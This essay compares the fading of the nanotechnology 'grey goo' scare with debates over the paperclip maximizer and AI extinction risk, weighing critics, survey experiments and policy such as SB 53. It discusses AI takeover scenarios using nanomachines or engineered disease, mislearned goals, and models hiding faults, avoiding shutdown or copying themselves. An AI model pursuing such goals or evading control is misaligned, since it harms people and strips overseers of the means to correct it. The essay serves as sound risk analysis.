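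Drexler wrote that physical law does not forbid grey goo, and the Institute's press release quotes him as saying only that nobody could build it with the tools of the day. In 1986 he had thought that a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause it, but he no longer believed this. Phoenix now said that runaway replication could only result from a deliberate and difficult engineering effort.

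Newspapers simplified this. Drexler complained that the Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons.

Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe nanotechnology's benefits without its risks, but he regretted the catchy name. If he had called the scenario "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", he wrote, it would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had talked sooner about desktop factories, because people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

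The duller name shows a gap in his argument about incentives. A manufacturer has no reason to build a runaway replicator, but somebody who wants to destroy things might. Phoenix and Drexler answered that other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. That is convincing for an army, which wants weapons it can control, but less so for a small group that has few resources and wants as much destruction as possible, since a replicator would supply its own resources.

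### Five different problems

By the middle of 2004, grey goo had five problems, which people often treated as one:

1. The machine might be physically impossible, as Smalley argued.
2. Nobody might have a reason to build it, as Drexler argued.
3. The picture was so vivid that it might crowd out more likely dangers.
4. Researchers and the people who funded them kept their distance from it.
5. Its own author had disowned it.

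The danger of grey goo would disappear completely only if it were physically impossible, and nobody had shown that it was. An accident is very unlikely because there is no practical reason to build a machine that could cause one, but this offers less protection against someone who intends harm.

The evidence that grey goo crowded out other dangers is mixed. Drexler said that it had, but offered no measure of how much. In Britain, the alarm over grey goo came shortly before a national study that drew attention to nanoparticles, so it may have helped publicize one of the more likely dangers. The danger that worried Drexler most received less attention. Critics who reassured the public by saying that assemblers could not work were also, in effect, dismissing the factories that he thought might start an arms race. He said that efforts to separate ordinary nanotechnology from grey goo had led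 to "false scientific denials" of his original ideas.

Drexler disowned grey goo because he thought that nobody had a reason to build it and that the idea distracted people. His disavowal is evidence to an outsider about the danger only if those reasons are good, and anyone who has already counted them shouldn't count his change of mind as a further objection. It probably influenced the public more than either reason did, because a headline about a pioneer slaying his own myth is easier to remember than an argument about factory design.

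### Did it fail on its merits, or did money push it aside?

There is direct evidence that research funding played a part. In his open letter, Drexler quotes Smalley as saying that people should not let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and that the National Nanotechnology Initiative should go forward. Baum reports that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support. Freitas and Merkle said in 2004 that the claim of impossibility "conveniently" removed any worry about nanotechnological weapons.

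The New Atlantis (2004), an American journal of technology and society, described a similar split in Washington. Mark Modzelewski, who led a nanotechnology business lobby, dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies. But according to the article, lawmakers who talked about the industrial promise of nanotechnology were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not products like stain-free trousers. If so, the industry was benefiting from Drexler's promises while disowning the dangers that came with them. The article adds that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. That is roughly true in the sense that nobody had proved assemblers impossible, but it was reasonable to doubt them without such proof, and it was up to their supporters to produce experiments.

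Money can't be the whole explanation, given the dates. Smalley described fat and sticky fingers in 1997, more than two years before the Initiative or Joy's essay. Drexler had moved towards factories by 1992. Freitas, who took grey goo seriously, judged in 2000 that an accident was very unlikely. Smalley's later change of view does fit the funding explanation. He went from "I think you can do it" with the right catalyst to "never" after grey goo had become a public embarrassment. This is only suggestive, because he had also had four more years to think about the chemistry.

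Drexler had an interest too, because he wanted a coordinated engineering programme to develop molecular manufacturing. He told Smalley that for a country to neglect it would be like disarming unilaterally. Foresight promised in its press release to calm people's fears. Both men needed public support for nanotechnology, which fear of grey goo threatened. Their agreement that the public should stop worrying about runaway replicators is therefore weaker evidence than if one of them had stood to gain from the fear.

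Accidental grey goo lost credibility largely because the self-replicating machine it requires would be very hard to design, and a factory would do the useful work better. Nobody refuted the deliberate version to the same extent. It dropped out of official discussion partly because nanoparticles were a more immediate concern, and probably also because influential people on both sides found it embarrassing.

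Grey goo also seemed a long way off, which is a fair reason to neglect a possible danger. *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in August 2004, called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark" but still expected great benefits from radical nanotechnology. Robin Hanson was more explicit about timing in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He agreed that physical law allows the full technology, but guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*. At that pace, the rest would take roughly another 60 to 240 years; Hanson's own figure was one to three centuries. One of his readers accepted the estimate if human minds did the work, but thought that sophisticated machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

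## Did the paperclip maximizer inherit grey goo's credibility problems?

Each of grey goo's five problems has a counterpart in arguments about the paperclip maximizer or the wider fear of AI that it illustrates. These parallels don't show inheritance, because almost any story about the end of the world will strike somebody as impossible, distracting or embarrassing. Inheritance in the strict sense requires a connection between the two, such as a critic who cites the failure of Drexler's nanotechnology as a reason to doubt the danger from AI.

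### Do AI disaster stories depend on molecular machines?

The most obvious connection is technical. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have Drexler's molecular manufacturing, and later scenarios kept that assumption. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that builds "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They might spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's bloodstreams and attack on a timer. They closely resemble Freitas's "gray dust", except that a planner decides when they attack.

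A computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The earliest use of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" that titotal could find was a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. Titotal warned that readers who searched for the phrase and found no scientific papers would assume Yudkowsky was making things up.

There was real research behind it, though. In the early 2000s Freitas, Merkle and others formed the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to build objects out of diamond by pressing molecules into place. They expected to have large-scale assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

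One of their simulated tools held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and pressed the pair onto a diamond surface. Attaching the carbon released about 3 electronvolts, roughly the energy of one chemical bond. But pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind took about 5 electronvolts, more than it took to pull the carbon back off the surface. The placement failed four times out of five, and with silicon in place of germanium it failed every time.

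This quantifies Smalley's sticky fingers problem. If each placement has a one in five chance of success, ten in a row would work about once in ten million attempts. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe but did not feel expert enough to rule out.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had criticised Drexler's ideas in detail. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor microscope images. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its atomic sharpness, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample to restore it, then move it back. They turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty added that nobody had yet used such microscopes to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

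This evidence favours Smalley, but it comes from one underfunded project and one material that is very hard to work with. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 pace of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it ever arrived.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not how fast human research was moving. His "wild guess" was a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, and about 5% that it would be made of diamondoid material. titotal agreed that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was very probably possible, but expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because an AI that relied on human laboratories would work at human speed and building an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought building one might take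 a year or two, and that people following a superintelligence's instructions would work much faster.

AI has improved faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected. This strengthens Kokotajlo's argument where the obstacle is a lack of ideas, but less so where it is slow lab work, such as the months Moriarty's group spent restoring tips and preparing surfaces.

The blogger bhauth made a broader case in the 2023 post *grey goo is unlikely*. Without water inside it, a cell-sized machine would seize up because its parts would stick together. It couldn't keep a vacuum inside either, since gas would leak in whenever it took in material. Controlled chemistry needs flexible molecules like enzymes, and at ordinary temperatures these shake too violently for a rigid arm to place anything precisely. One commenter objected that bhauth treated each problem separately, when a designer might avoid several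 at once by changing several things together. For example, electricity or mechanical power could cross into a vacuum chamber without the energy-carrying molecules that cells use.

bhauth still allowed that a superintelligent AI might have plausible ways of taking over societies or killing most of humanity. Only worrying about grey goo was, in bhauth's words, "a waste of time".

### Taking the nanotechnology out

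*For FAI*, a LessWrong post from about 2013 by a reader who worked on materials, had already proposed separating the two dangers. It complained that putting molecular nanotechnology into arguments about AI "harms the credibility of AI researchers". An AI takeover using nanotechnology is less probable than an AI takeover by any means, so the detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. The writer readily accepted that a clever enough machine could gain control by manipulating people and rigging elections.

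A commenter answered that nanotechnology was only one of perhaps a dozen powerful technologies an AI might develop, so at least one would probably work. If twelve technologies each had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 93%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If slow experiments hold back nanotechnology, they may hold back several of the others too.

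Yudkowsky and Nate Soares largely followed the post's advice in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle of the book is a story about an AI named Sable, which, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, kills off humanity with a cancer engineered in a laboratory. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose a takeover in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if nothing like nanotechnology were possible.

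They haven't given the technology up, though. The supplement describes replicators that drift around the world until nearly everyone has inhaled one, and then all release a tiny dose of botulinum toxin. It also cites Freitas for the claim that airborne machines could black out the sky in under three days while consuming the entire biosphere. This conflates two of his scenarios. The gray dust that would darken the sky in two days feeds on carbon dioxide, while other machines eat the living matter. The supplement does add that Freitas's figures are neither an upper nor a lower limit, and that the true minimum time might be three hours or thirty days.

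Molecular machines also appear at the end of the book, where a superintelligence uses the oceans as coolant and boils them. Another page of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, refers readers to Freitas's paper on ecophagy for this. Boiling the oceans would take nearly 4 × 10²⁷ joules, almost 40,000 times the energy in all living matter, so the machines would need a power source like nuclear fusion.

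The argument survives without nanotechnology, but in a weaker form. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity 90% of the time with molecular machines and 60% of the time without them. At Kokotajlo's even odds that it could build such machines, its overall chance of success is 75%. A proof that the machines are impossible would lower this to 60%, but it would lower the chance of grey goo to zero.

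A slower takeover would also give people more time to notice and respond. An AI without molecular machines would still need power stations, chip factories and somebody to repair them. If people did this work, killing them early would disable the AI too, so it would have to build up robots and industry first. Bostrom's premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage therefore depends partly on whether molecular assemblers are possible, a question that Drexler and Smalley left open.

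### Wanting a capable machine without wanting paperclips

Drexler argued that a manufacturer had no reason to build a runaway replicator. Nobody wants a paperclip maximizer either. According to the encyclopedia entry on GreaterWrong, paperclips make a good example because people are very unlikely to choose such a goal.

However, customers would pay for almost everything in the paperclip story except the paperclips. A nanotechnology company would have no use for a machine that digests leaves and copies itself in a field, and designing one would be extremely hard. But AI companies do want systems that make long plans, get round obstacles and keep going until the job is finished. The same entry lists other goals that somebody might well ask for and that could end just as badly, including curing cancer and increasing the number of smiles.

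Drexler's argument about incentives assumes that a dangerous machine requires a dangerous design, so it has very little force against the mislearned version, in which nobody chooses the goal.

Customers want an AI system that stops when they tell it to, and one that pursued a single aim at any cost would be a terrible product. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train systems not to behave that way. Such training works well for faults that show up in ordinary use, but less well for those that appear only when the system is powerful enough to get its way, or that the system has a reason to hide.

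Recent critics have focused on other parts of the argument. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides the case for extinction into an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and disputes each. None of these is a claim about molecular machines or what anyone wants to build.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Drexler had made much the same complaint about grey goo, but in the case of AI, someone has tested whether the complaint is true.

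*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits.

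Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
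|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | less than 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | less than 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
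| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more possible and, if anything, made immediate harm seem more possible too. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 points towards distraction. It makes sense psychologically, since losing a job may seem a smaller matter just after reading about extinction. But the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it disappeared in the larger Study 3. Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because half the people in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had only Americans.

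These are good experiments on what people think shortly after reading headlines, but they don't measure what editors put on the front page, which research gets funded or what legislatures make time for. A person can rate every risk as serious, but editors, funders and legislators have limited space, money and time, so they have to choose. Drexler's complaint was mostly about choices of that kind, and the surveys don't show whether it also applies to AI.

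Some evidence suggests that extinction doesn't hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out much else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people.

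Vivid stories might still mislead specialists. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books such as Bostrom's make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

In *Big bang, low bar*, a direct reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he proposes the airlines' rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights. He points out that the editors of *Nature* could not possibly have known that the danger from AI was below that level.

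By the same rule, officials dropped grey goo too soon. Nobody in 2004 had shown that the chance of a deliberate release was anywhere near as low as one in ten million. Price accepts that it is reasonable in general to object that his rule would give weight to any story with a terrible enough ending, however unlikely. But he says the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny, so his defence depends on how good those estimates are. Price wants people to consider short-term and long-term risks together, as Hoes and Gilardi also recommend.

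### Religion, science fiction and the law

Critics who keep their distance from AI risk have different objections. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), published on his blog Amor Mundi, the American writer Dale Carrico compared hopes for superintelligence to theology. He matched omniscience with "superintelligence", omnipotence with greatly enhanced powers and long life, and perfect goodness with "superabundance". Believers, he wrote, were joining a "Robot Cult" when they could have been working with other people on actual problems. The essay is about promises of salvation, not the paperclip maximizer. A reader replied that Carrico should be careful about applying the label to everyone who thought powerful AI was possible this century and would be very important.

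Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, challenged the disaster scenario itself in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They could settle the question by calculating that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, but AI risk offered no similar calculation. According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he called it a "nerd Apocalypse" and "string theory for computer programmers", interesting but completely inaccessible to experiment.

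That last charge was fairer in 2016 than it is now. Researchers have since tested whether models avoid shutdown, copy themselves and take forbidden shortcuts, although none of these tests involved a superintelligence. Cegłowski also observed that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, which illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee control. But people put cats into carriers without persuading them, so control doesn't always require persuasion.

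The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for IEET, made nearly the opposite complaint to Carrico's. He found Bostrom's scenario "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. He thought a disaster that killed many people but not everyone was much more likely, and he admired the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn for asking how society might rebuild and even improve after one. He also wondered why the scenario had no cyborgs, since people might merge with their machines instead of facing them as rivals. Fuller objects to Bostrom's attitude but gives no reason why a machine with the wrong goal would stop.

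More recent critics often discuss the hopes for AI and the fears about it together. Farrell (2025), reviewing Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* for Lawfare, notes that it opens with Yudkowsky, who looks forward to perfect health and immortality if AI goes well and expects extinction if it doesn't. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender have urged people to focus on AI's real harms instead of end-of-humanity "hype". Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has also dismissed the danger of extinction. Other leading researchers, including Bengio and Russell, take it seriously, so the people who build AI disagree about extinction much more openly than the nanotechnologists of 2004 did about grey goo.

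Grey goo threatened nanotechnology's funding, and people suspected scientists of denying the danger for money. Heads of AI companies, by contrast, signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* suggested that an all-powerful machine was good publicity, since it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. People now suspect the companies of promoting AI doom for money, though neither suspicion settles whether the danger is real.

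Governments have also responded very differently to the two risks. Official studies of nanotechnology soon turned from grey goo to nanoparticles, but AI risk was discussed at the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and Britain held an AI safety summit that November.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this worry by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The July 2026 test incident hurt nobody, so it would not have met that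 part of the definition of a critical safety incident.

Lawmakers didn't need to believe in the paperclip maximizer to pass this legislation. The definition covers a model that gets out of control for any reason, and 50 deaths is far short of human extinction. Official attention does show that the danger, unlike grey goo, has not dropped out of public policy, but it isn't evidence that the worst case will happen.

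### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky has come to regret the word "paperclip", as Drexler regretted "grey goo". He later said he should have talked about tiny molecular squiggles, which would have made it harder to imagine a factory owner giving a careless order. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message where he first explained the idea, but nobody seems to have claimed the money.

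Volunteers on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, renamed the encyclopedia entry to match. According to the Alignment Forum's revision history, they changed "paperclips" to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and added a note that many readers had drawn the wrong lesson, namely that the problem was a badly chosen goal. At first they presented the intended lesson as fact. A later version attributes it to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it. That is more careful, because his 2003 message leaves unclear what he meant.

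The entry is only partly corrected. Further down, it still quotes Bostrom's "paperclip manufacturing facilities" and recommends that designers explicitly program an AI with human values, or with the ability to infer them. That advice fits the version in which the AI's goal is misspecified, not the one in which it is mislearned.

Drexler's change of mind in 2004 went much further, because he wanted people to stop worrying about the scenario itself. Yudkowsky changed his example but kept his prediction, and in 2025 he co-wrote a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom, whose paper contains the factory version, had no part in the renaming.

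However, the correction makes the prediction harder to test. A critic could prepare for a machine that makes paperclips, but nobody can say beforehand what a mislearned goal will be. An author who explains after fifteen years that most people misunderstood the example may also seem to be changing the claim. Yudkowsky made a similar change to "diamondoid bacteria". In a reply to titotal's post, he wrote that he now mostly says "covalently bonded", because the older word made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. By changing the term, he avoids a difficult question about one material without answering it.

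### Has anyone used grey goo against AI risk?

There are few clear cases of the paperclip maximizer directly inheriting grey goo's credibility problems. The best example comes from Richard Jones, a physicist who criticised Drexler's designs in the 2000s. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, on his blog Soft Machines, he looks back at the transhumanist predictions of 2005 and finds "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. He treats today's hopes for superintelligence as part of the same tradition. One failed prediction is a fair reason to look harder at others from the same people, but AI has advanced enormously since 2005.

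According to titotal, the philosopher Émile Torres called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and gave them as a reason to dismiss AI risk. In this case, nanotechnology did damage the credibility of the argument about AI, as the LessWrong post had warned ten years earlier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, but he listed diamondoid bacteria and "relentless references to paper-clips" among the things that had made it feel unreal to him.

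Other comparisons between the two don't support dismissing AI risk. bhauth cites grey goo against Yudkowsky's nanobots but not against the possibility of an AI takeover. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley wrote that nanotechnology had been "the artificial intelligence of its time", with its own existential risk. They concluded that AI developers should consult a wider range of people, as nanotechnologists had learned to do after protests and a bombing campaign against researchers. They did not argue that AI risk would fade as grey goo had.

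A fairer use of the history is to examine the forecasters' record. titotal points out that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and that Drexler had been suggesting 2015. Both were badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust their circle's predicted dates for superintelligence. Their errors are weaker evidence about whether a machine with a bad goal would be dangerous, because that doesn't depend on when somebody builds one.

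The worry also spread far beyond that circle. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction once AI reaches human level. Those researchers may be wrong, but few of them can have come to the worry through an expectation of nanotechnology.
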